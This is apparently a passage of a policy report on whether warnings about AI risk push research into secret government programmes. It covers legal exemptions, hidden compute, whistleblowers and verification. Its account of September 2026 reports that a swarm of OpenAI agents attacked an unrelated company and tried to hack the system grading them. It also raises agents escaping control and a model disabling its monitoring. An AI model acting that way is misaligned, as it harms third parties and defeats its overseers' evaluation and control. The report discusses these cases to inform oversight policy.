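Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, has collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, dropped or never built a technology, although he warns that many need much more investigation. Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed.

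Most of these examples provide little evidence about public alarm. Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) attributes many of them to cost, political infighting or diplomacy. He thinks only a few were really due to worries about risk, treaty commitments, a country's reputation or public pressure.

The role of opposition is clearer in three cases from *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The three are nuclear power, geoengineering (here, spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet) and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. No secret programme is known to have taken over the work in any of these cases.

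Geoengineering is the most striking of the three cases. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts its direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and its possible benefit to the world at roughly $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. Yet most climate scientists oppose the research, and campaigners fight individual experiments. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a leading atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo by publishing a paper on geoengineering. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. That suggests scientists had been avoiding the subject rather than working on it in secret.

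But it was often unclear who would have profited from these technologies. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the three cases show strong resistance to temptation. Much of the gain from nuclear power is cleaner air for everyone, and a drug company would not necessarily have earned more by finishing a covid vaccine two months sooner. None of the three offers an army an obvious advantage over its enemies, and there would be little benefit in keeping a power station secret. AI Impacts lists various weapons only as plausible cases it has not investigated. The evidence for lasting restraint is therefore weakest for the technologies that armed forces most want.

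### Undiscovered programmes and famous scandals

A secret programme that nobody has discovered cannot appear in this evidence, so the displacement claim may look weaker than it is. Among the eight cases, the hidden American nuclear tests came out 30 years after the treaty, the British discovery of public-key cryptography after 27 years, and Sweden's plutonium studies after about 25. Reporters learned within five months where Total Information Awareness had moved, but only because insiders talked. If the 2014 pause did push a virus project into a secret laboratory, the public might not hear of it until the 2040s.

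Searching the open literature would not necessarily reveal secret research. Thousands of inventions placed under secrecy orders during the war left very little trace in print. Gross traced new technical words that first appeared in the titles of secret wartime patents, and found that they became noticeably more common in books and other patents only from 1945, when the government lifted most of the orders.

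The other problem is that people who argue from history retell the scandals, because those come with documents and people to blame, and this makes the claim look stronger than it is. Few people remember the DARPA project to recognise people by their walk, which simply ended, or the Fort Detrick scientists who left weapons work. Maas makes a similar point about weapons, that people remember failures of arms control better than designs that nobody built. The eight cases are famous mostly because something dramatic happened in them, so concealment is probably more common among them than among halted research in general.

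There is no reason to think the two errors cancel out, since nobody knows how large either is. Studies that start with a whole field, as the stem-cell study did, avoid the bias towards scandals but can still miss secret work.

One partial remedy is to track scientists instead of papers, because a secret laboratory needs staff. The fall in doctoral recruits to the defence industry after the Pentagon's cuts is evidence of this kind. Scientists who join a classified programme also tend to stop publishing, as Georgy Flerov noticed about American physicists in 1942. Anyone who suspects that gain-of-function research moved into secret programmes after 2014 could look for virologists who stopped publishing.

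## How openly to speak about AI risk

In the eight cases, public warnings rarely led a state to start dangerous work. But Wickham Steed's article about germ warfare prompted British research, and Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda's enemies had drawn its attention to biological weapons. In both cases, the content of the warning attracted people. Somebody who worries about AI therefore has to choose what to say in public as well as whether to say anything.

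### Nuclear analogies

The argument for restraint is that governments may treat a warning about AI as a reason to pursue it. If a scientist says that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, a defence minister may conclude that it is also as useful, and might start a crash programme to get it before a rival does or take over the companies that build it. Either would put more AI research under military control, even though nobody had stopped any research in the open.

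Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They thought talk of a race was dangerous even if no race existed, because it makes countries feel insecure and less willing to cooperate, and so could start a real one. Countries in a real race would be tempted to neglect safety. The fear is reasonable, but the paper did not measure the effect, and people can warn about disaster without talking about a race.

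Comparisons with nuclear weapons have since become very common in government. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, as Gibbons (2026) notes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. In February 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department also posted that the United States "WILL WIN" the next Manhattan Project, according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* Gibbons thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy. She does find the nuclear comparison helpful in one respect, because an American president can order a nuclear launch alone and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a dangerous model.

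These officials wanted a race, so they compared AI to the Manhattan Project, which gave the United States a weapon that no other country had. In a one-sentence statement of May 2023, AI researchers and executives instead put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That comparison gives a defence minister much less reason to want the technology, since no country wins a pandemic and hardly any would win a nuclear war. Some readers may still remember only the word "nuclear". *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

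It is hard to know whether officials got the idea that AI brings power from people warning them about it, because they could easily have thought of it themselves. In September 2017, when far fewer people were alarmed about AI, Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever led in AI would rule the world.

### David Sacks on nationalisation

In June 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blamed AI executives for a different danger, that the federal government might take half the ownership of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed this in a bill, which Sacks opposed but admitted appealed even to conservatives. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) quotes his post of 5 June, in which he wrote that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI had begun to take back their predictions of mass job losses, "but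 the damage to public trust is done".

In Sacks's version, fear leads to state control through voters worried about their jobs, and the military plays little part. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, gave a similar warning that week, telling other executives that the momentum was with "people who want to nationalize" the laboratories (Fortune (2026)). In August the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders also made a non-military argument for state control. They proposed nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic if investors rejected them, so that their models would serve the public (Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*).

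Sacks was at least partly right. Trump was considering a "partnership" that might pay Americans dividends from AI companies, and he said it would make people like AI more. That suggests public worry had made government stakes more attractive to him. But according to Ma, Altman had first suggested the idea to Trump in early 2025, so it did not originate with worried voters.

Public ownership also need not mean secrecy. Senator Sanders wanted the government to share the profits and block harmful decisions, and a state-owned laboratory can publish its research. The danger is that a large government stake could give officials enough control over a company's research to classify it.

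The American government came closest to seizing an AI company's work in February 2026, when Pete Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, notes that the dispute made nationalisation a public question. The military was already using Claude, so Hegseth did not need a warning about extinction to see how useful it was.

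Sacks has trouble following his own advice. He described Anthropic's Mythos model as "at the level of a cyber weapon" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). In a June post, he warned that a government AI would have "totalistic power over information, decision-making, and human behavior". He meant to put conservatives off, but it is difficult to argue against giving the state a technology without describing what the state would gain, and an ambitious autocrat could read that description as a recommendation.

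### What silence would cost

Staying silent in public would hide little from a capable government. The Soviet biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov learned about genetic engineering from scientific journals, and in 2026 AI companies privately told the NSA about weaknesses in encryption months before the public heard of them. Governments can also try the products. Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that AI was unlike nuclear weapons because consumers could use the best models. The companies now have some stronger models they have not released, but an intelligence officer can still learn a lot from the ones on sale.

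Secrecy also removes critics. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who leads the AI Futures Project, argued this in the group's 2025 essay against training AGI in secret. He worried about losing outside safety research and about concentration of power. If only a few people know that a very powerful system exists, they can decide whom it serves before anyone else can object.

In July 1945 seventy Manhattan Project scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first refused published terms of surrender. They had to send it through official channels, and Truman apparently never saw it. An article on ZNetwork argues that wartime secrecy suppressed the scientists' dissent. Had he seen the petition, Truman might well have ignored it, but the public could not debate it because both it and the bomb were secret.

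People cannot demand limits on a programme they don't know about. After OpenAI announced its military contract and drew criticism, it added its clause on bought personal data in March 2026. If the contract had been secret, only officials and employees could have asked for the clause.

None of this justifies publishing everything. A voter who wants limits on military AI needs to know that a programme exists, what it is for and who checks it, but does not need instructions for an attack.

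### Four kinds of message

Much of the disagreement about openness comes from treating all warnings alike. The table separates four messages, with invented examples.

| Message | Example | Main danger in saying it |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives power | "The first country to build it will dominate the others" | A government decides it must have it |
| AI may escape control | "Developers cannot be sure that a very capable system will obey" | Officials conclude that only they can be trusted to build it |
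| How a specific harm is done | "These steps would shut down a hospital's computers" | Somebody follows the steps |
| What developers and governments are doing | "This agency tests models before release, and nobody outside checks the tests" | Details help a spy or a rival |

In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined information hazards as risks of harm from the spread of true information. Three of the many types he listed are useful here. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when people draw attention to something already known that others had overlooked.

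Idea and attention hazards are the ones likely to attract new states or groups, because they can give them an aim they didn't have. Claims that AI gives power are an example. Data hazards mostly help people who already have the aim, so there is a good case for withholding instructions whether or not they attract anyone new.

False claims can also attract people, though Bostrom's definition leaves them out. Steed's claim about German germ tests, for instance, was probably false. Exaggerating what AI can do for an army might therefore do as much harm as describing it accurately.

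Warnings that AI may escape control should make it less attractive to officials, because a weapon they may not be able to control is worth less. But officials may believe that their own engineers would be more careful than anyone else's. Such warnings also tend to imply that AI is very powerful, and a system that could seize the internet sounds worth having.

By 2026 the US and Chinese governments already knew that AI had military value, so one more speech about it probably does little to increase their interest. A speech could matter more if it reached a small state or a terrorist group, or if it described a use of AI that armies had neglected.

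People also cannot avoid talking about power, because Kokotajlo's fear that a few people might take control makes sense only if AI would give them the means. It is safer to say what citizens could lose and who could prevent that loss, and to avoid ranking countries by who will win.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

In September 2026 governments had to respond to unusually loud warnings about AI. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI laboratories had signed a letter that July asking the US government to build the means to pace development. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and told the BBC there was a strong chance that everyone could die in the immediate future if progress did not slow.

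On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an AI company unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed his general direction within nine hours (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

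Amodei also used a nuclear analogy, but he took it from arms control. He wrote that Cold War treaties had capped the number of missiles while "preserving each country's deterrent" (ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026)). Elsewhere in the essay he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger, and that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead allowed. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, saw a contradiction and asked why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy supplies and alliances.

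Trump accepted the idea of a race but rejected the danger. On 13 September he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". The next day he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, and Beijing said the calls came from a "Cold War playbook". The passages about a Chinese lead made this proposal easier for Beijing to dismiss, though it might have dismissed any proposal from an American company.

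Critics could also point to the speakers' interests. Sacks suspected the companies of trying to write rules that would handicap newer rivals, and told them they could slow down without anyone's permission. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition was dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public.

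On 29 September Trump promised never to "stifle" AI and signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The same day he ordered federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence", according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In early December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

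Trump heard warnings of human extinction from the people who build AI, and his main response was to let them police themselves. This is some evidence against the view that frightening talk leads governments to seize AI. The warnings did not start him racing to develop it either. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) recounts that in January 2025 he had already revoked the previous administration's order on AI oversight and told agencies to plan for lasting American dominance. But one president over three months is a small sample, and another might take the danger more seriously and want control of AI because of it.

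Some later changes brought AI closer to the security agencies and the president. For example, an intelligence official was chosen to chair the Super Intelligence Force. By November the White House had also asked staff at the civilian centre that tests AI models to report to it informally (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). It is unclear whether the September warnings contributed to either change, since the NSA and the companies had reportedly been discussing encryption since the summer.

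The government had already used much stronger powers in June, when it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks under export control laws. Officials feared that users could get round the models' cybersecurity safeguards. They seem to have been reacting to what those particular models could do, and probably not to a general warning about AI.

### What surveys show about framing

Surveys provide only a little evidence that wording matters. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans for their report *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. In one experiment, they randomly assigned people to read a nationalist message, a message about the risks of an arms race, a message about common humanity, or no message. The messages did little to change people's preferences about investing in military AI or cooperating with China. This is weak evidence against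 the fear that a few words about a race will make voters want one, because people usually hear such words many times, and AI was much less familiar in 2018.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three larger experiments in 2025, with a total of 10,800 participants. Reading about AI as a threat to human existence made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias. So warnings can change what people fear, but this does not show that frightened people want the army to take charge.

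In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans preferred to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development. Garekar reports that by September 2026, worsening public opinion of AI was putting pressure on Congress to act. But polls in which everyone gets the same question cannot show how a nuclear analogy affects the answers.

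The largest gap in the evidence is that the experiments above tested ordinary members of the public, not the ministers, generals and intelligence chiefs who decide whether to start a secret programme. A better experiment would describe the same AI risk to defence staff as either a loss of control or a decisive weapon, then ask them to set a budget. Without such evidence, the claim that nuclear analogies encourage governments to take over AI research rests on plausible reasoning and a few anecdotes, and even the best-known precedent, the 1939 warning to Roosevelt about the bomb, is weak support for it.

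### Rewriting a warning

Speakers can reduce the risk of attraction without waiting for better evidence, because it costs them little to change their wording. Two points from Amodei's September essay run roughly as follows:

Within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the internet. A Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, so democracies can slow down only as far as their own lead allows.

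A defence planner could read the first sentence as the description of a weapon and the second as a reason to get it first. The same warning could run:

In July a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers that nobody had told them to attack, and tried to hack the system grading them. Milder incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. More capable agents that behaved like this could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage across the internet within 6 to 12 months. Agents that ignore their instructions would be no safer under military control. Developers need time to prevent such damage, but democracies can slow down only so far unless China does too.

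The new version keeps the forecast, the scale of the damage and the problem of China. It begins with the failure, so readers learn that the agents disobeyed before they learn how much the agents could do. It now describes China as a country whose cooperation would help, rather than as a rival for a prize. The last sentence is new, and a speaker should include it only if they believe it.

The rewrite loses Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would be dangerous in itself. Somebody who shares that view cannot honestly hide it whenever the subject comes up, but they could argue for it separately and say exactly which abilities they fear and why. Bauschard complained that the essay asserted this danger more than demonstrated it.

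An intelligence analyst would still see that agents able to do so much damage might interest an army. The change is more likely to affect politicians and journalists, who often repeat only the most striking sentence of a warning.

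## What the cases mean for regulating frontier AI

In several of the cases, such as Total Information Awareness, work continued where a rule had exempted it. Most laws on frontier AI also exempt some government work, so a strict rule for companies could still let military and intelligence agencies do the work it prohibits.

### Who the laws exempt

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest exemption. Article 2(3), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor.

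The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The official reasons, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, are that EU treaties leave national security to each country and that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. Many companies still fall under the Act because the exemption covers only exclusive use, so a firm that sells the same system to hospitals and armies has to comply. A military system also comes under the Act if the police start to use it. But the Act doesn't apply to an army that buys a civilian system and adapts it for war.

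*The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, argues that this exemption contradicts earlier EU case law. It also warns that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, so an interior ministry has some room to describe a police tool as a national security one.

American laws exempt government work less openly. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Legislators added this exemption by amendment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The same words appear in the New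 York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and the main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| | Whom the main duties cover | Classified work by a company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Company may redact; law yields to a conflicting federal contract |
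| New York RAISE Act | Same revenue test, nongovernmental bodies only | Company may redact |
| Illinois SB 315 (Senate text) | Same revenue test, nongovernmental bodies only | Company may redact, and may restrict how auditors handle material |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Company may redact |

A federal laboratory would probably escape all four, since it earns little or no revenue. States generally can't regulate the federal government anyway, so only Congress or the president could close this gap.

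A company that works for the Pentagon must still follow the state laws, but it doesn't have to assess the danger from the Pentagon's lawful use of its model. California normally requires developers to report within 15 days that a model has escaped control and hurt someone. A secrecy clause in a federal contract could probably override that duty.

Congress has been slow to take up the question. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis (2026), *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Congressman Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Under the bill's definitions, such rules would probably bind only companies, although agents that broke out of a military network could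 do just as much damage.

Another bill would bring company models closer to the weapons programme. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme inside the Department of Energy for the most powerful models (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The department has experts in dangerous technology, but it also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

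In June 2026 President Trump set some rules for the government's own AI in a memorandum, NSPM-11. It replaced a Biden-era directive built around civil rights and privacy, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). ML Strategies notes that the memorandum bars national security agencies from using AI for censorship or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already illegal.

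### Could a government build frontier AI in secret?

How easily a government could hide a frontier AI project depends on how advanced the AI has to be. The American laws count a model as frontier AI if its training took more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. About 29,000 of them could reach the threshold in 100 days, using around 40 megawatts of power. Plenty of ordinary data centres use that much, so a government could hide a project of this size fairly easily.

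Leading models need much more. The largest AI sites now draw a gigawatt or more, about as much as a large nuclear reactor supplies. These are rough figures for a site of one gigawatt, assuming that each chip uses 2 kilowatts including its cooling and networking:

| Input | Rough amount | What outsiders could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 500,000 | Huge orders from the few firms that make them |
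| Power | 1 gigawatt | New power lines, gas turbines and cooling equipment |
| Staff | Hundreds to thousands of specialists | Well-known researchers who change jobs and stop publishing |
| Money | $35–60 billion, on industry estimates from 2025 | A very large item in somebody's budget |

A data centre used to train frontier AI in secret would be very hard to hide. In 2025 an environmental group photographed xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, from the air and counted 35 gas turbines, though the company had applied for permits for only 15. But a photograph does not show which model the chips are training or who ordered it, and a government could pass the site off as an ordinary cloud service.

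The money would be easier to disguise than the turbines. The site would cost about half to four-fifths of the national intelligence budget for fiscal 2025, which is too much to hide there in a single year. But the Pentagon has openly requested $46 billion for its AI Arsenal and platform, which is within the range of the site's cost. If Congress approved that request, voters would know they were paying for military AI, but not necessarily what kind.

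Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have skills relevant to frontier AI, few enough for an intelligence agency to follow. Tracking them may become a less reliable way to detect secret projects as AI systems take over more of the research, because each project will need fewer people.

Small experiments are even harder to find. Scher cites an earlier study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. A team could do that in an office. But many ideas that work on eight chips fail at full scale, so the team would eventually need a large site to find out which ones were useful.

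### Secret control of an existing company

A government that wants secret frontier AI can get it without building anything, by signing a classified contract with a company that already has the chips, power and staff, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic and OpenAI. It can also pressure a company that refuses, as Pete Hegseth did with Anthropic.

Such a contract would not change how the company's data centre looks from outside. Tracking chip sales would not reveal it either, because the company bought its chips openly. American classification rules make this route easy, since research becomes eligible for secrecy once a company does it for the government. Most of the military AI work in the earlier cases took this form, so it is the more likely danger in the next few years. Governments therefore need ways to oversee contracts as well as find hidden buildings.

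### Equal duties for state and private developers

Congress could remove the exemptions and require companies doing classified work and federal laboratories to test their models, write safety plans and report accidents, as other developers must. Officials with security clearances would receive the classified parts. The 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens supports this option, since it has no exemption for defence work.

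Equal duties would be hard to enforce, because the pathogen policy's main penalty, the loss of grants, would not deter an agency with its own budget. An AI law could instead require a named official to certify each model's safety, and could stop the project's funding if the official refused.

Armies have their own reasons to want such rules. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) found in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that no binding standards govern how countries design, test or deploy military AI. They warn that a targeting system trained in forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its users may not find out until they are fighting there.

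Commanders would object that a review could delay a weapon while a rival pressed ahead. This would be a fair objection in wartime, though a faster review for urgent projects, as in the pathogen policy, would partly meet it. It would be harder to answer the objection that a rival had no such rules at all.

### Inspectors and legislators with clearances

Somebody outside the project has to check the secret parts. One model is the Illinois law's annual independent audits of large developers, which begin in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audits the law's biggest departure from the California and New York laws. Under the Senate's text, auditors see unredacted documents, but a developer may require them to read these on its premises and forbid them to take copies. Inspectors with security clearances could work in much the same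 way inside a classified programme. Scher mentions another precedent, the inspectors the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

The cases give mixed evidence on whether insiders use such access well. John Sheehan's committee at MIT delayed a missile proposal because it could see the laboratory's plans and had the power to hold them up. Sweden's parliamentary defence committee also had the right to see secret papers, but FOA's plutonium studies still went ahead. In 2003 members of Congress knew more than the public about the data-mining projects and used a classified annex to keep them going.

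A security clearance is not much use unless the inspector can also halt work or speak publicly about it. Inspectors should be able to publish a short unclassified finding, such as "this programme has not completed its safety tests", even if the evidence stays secret. A few dozen inspectors would add little to the risk of leaks, since a large AI project would already employ many more people, though intelligence officials could reasonably worry about widening access.

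### Whistleblowers in classified work

California's law bars frontier developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and the Illinois text is similar. But state officials usually have no right to see classified information, so an engineer on a Pentagon contract could break the law by fully explaining the problem to them.

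A 1998 federal law lets intelligence staff and contractors take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence committees of Congress after going to an inspector general. The law excludes differences of opinion about public policy. An agency could probably use that exclusion to dismiss an engineer's warning that a model is too dangerous to run, as long as running it breaks no rule. Congress could fix this by listing events that staff may always report, such as a failed safety test or a model disabling its monitoring.

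The CIA's hidden toxin is the best evidence for this option. In 1973 the agency's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report activities outside its charter, and two years later an officer came forward and exposed the stock. Edward Snowden's leak shows what can happen when staff have no channel they trust. He revealed the campaign against encryption, but he also took a great many unrelated documents.

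Paying informants might help too. Scher suggests copying the reward scheme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. It pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Secret agencies don't pay fines, so Congress would have to set aside money for the rewards. Investigators would also have to deal with some false claims.

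### Counting the models that officials block

If the NSA is holding back unreleased models, as one journalist reported in December 2026, the government could publish how many it has reviewed, delayed and blocked each year. Outsiders currently don't know the rules for these reviews. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had not released its framework for reviewing models, so nobody could tell which models it covered or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments.

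Publishing a count would reveal very little sensitive information. The government already publishes its total intelligence spending, and officials have disclosed how many inventions were under secrecy orders. California, New York and Illinois will publish anonymous yearly summaries of safety incidents at AI companies.

There are so few leading companies, however, that a rival reading a report of one blocked model might guess which company had built it, and perhaps what it could do. Delaying the report by six months or a year would reduce that risk. The more serious limitation is that the count would not show whether officials had good reasons for blocking the models. If they blocked ten, they could have prevented a disaster each time or repeatedly punished one company. The count would at least prompt legislators with security clearance to ask whether the decisions were justified.

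Dual_EC_DRBG is the strongest case for this, because the public did not know how large a role the NSA had in the standard.

### Classifying AI research

Congress could also make some AI research secret from the start, as the Atomic Energy Act does for information about nuclear weapons design. That information is "born secret", meaning it is classified by default, even if a private citizen works it out independently. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, propose the Act as a model for research that could help someone build dangerous AI.

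They expect limits on publication to face legal challenges. Stopping someone from publishing is a prior restraint on speech, which American judges presume unconstitutional unless the government shows a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" danger. Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program, and a district court sided with him in 1996. The Supreme Court never ruled on the case, so the law is still unsettled.

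Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers it learns in training. If so, the government could more easily restrict the release of a finished model than the publication of a paper.

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known to have one. This has been cited as evidence that nuclear secrecy may have worked, but it is probably due more to the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium. Swedish researchers learned a good deal about bomb design but never had the material. The closest equivalent to that material for AI is advanced chips, which are much easier to control than ideas.

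Some secrecy does protect the public, though. Fermi's measurement of carbon was worth withholding, and so were the attacks on encryption that AI models found in 2026. The same goes for the recipe for a more contagious virus, or the weights of a model that can write such a recipe. Each is a specific piece of information that helps an attacker much more than a citizen.

A born-secret rule for AI research would cover far more than that, because papers that show how to make a model more capable often also help others test it or make it safer. The rule would also push open research into classified programmes by law, since scientists who wanted to continue would need clearances and a government sponsor. This is close to what opponents of AI rules say public alarm will cause.

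### A national project or public ownership

A national project would bring the leading developers together under the government. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare it with three other paths and rate the dangers of each:

| Path | AI escapes control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
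| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, few rules | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The two authors rate the risk of misuse as low because a single project could apply the same safeguards everywhere and keep models away from terrorists. But such a project could also start an arms race and help a small group seize power. The ratings are the authors' own judgement, and both work for MIRI, which wants a halt. The halt looks good partly because it is rated on the assumption that it succeeds.

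Other people want public ownership because they distrust the companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues that the government should use the Defense Production Act to take over the AI companies without compensation, partly because they are becoming part of the security state. Hegseth threatened to use that law against Anthropic for nearly the opposite purpose. Congress would therefore have to write limits on military use into any takeover, or the next defence secretary could inherit everything Ackerman wants to take from the companies.

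Sweden's AB Atomenergi is the clearest warning against relying on government control, which did not keep this civilian company out of secret work on plutonium for weapons. Stanford offers some support for ownership as a safeguard, since the university had a say over its research institute until the institute was sold. Much depends on whether the owner publishes accounts and gives critics access. A public laboratory that reported its models, budget and accidents might be easier to oversee than a private company with classified contracts, but governments have rarely run strategic technology that openly.

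### International limits with verification

An agreement between countries could cover military and civilian AI together. Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on AI research. For declared sites, these include automatic reviews of training code, on-site inspectors and checks on what the chips are running. For secret projects, he relies mainly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work, and he considers unknown data centres the hardest problem.

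The checks could still make a secret project much less useful. Its researchers might test ideas on a few hidden chips, but if inspectors reviewed every large training run on known chips, the researchers would need a large hidden site to train a large model in secret.

Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level if governments made the work a crime, though he calls the figure speculative. If all the remaining work were secret and no new work joined it, the break-even rule implies that it would have to be between 10 and 100 times as dangerous as open work before the ban raised the total risk. That is a high threshold, though the remaining work could reach it, because the people who carried on might be the most reckless or the best funded.

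Verification also has problems. Inspectors could steal commercial or military secrets. Scher acknowledges that some of the methods on the list, such as lie detectors and software that monitors researchers' computers, would also be useful to a government that wanted to harass its critics. And countries may not use the powers they have. The treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

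The biological weapons treaty is the strongest warning against limits without inspections, since the Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. Inspections of Fort Detrick and Pine Bluff might also have given Soviet officials good reason to doubt that the Americans had hidden their germ weapons instead of giving them up.

The limits of verification can shape what a treaty bans. The 1963 test ban left underground tests legal largely because countries disagreed over inspections. If an AI treaty exempted military data centres because they are too sensitive to inspect, governments would have an obvious place to continue the research it restricted elsewhere.
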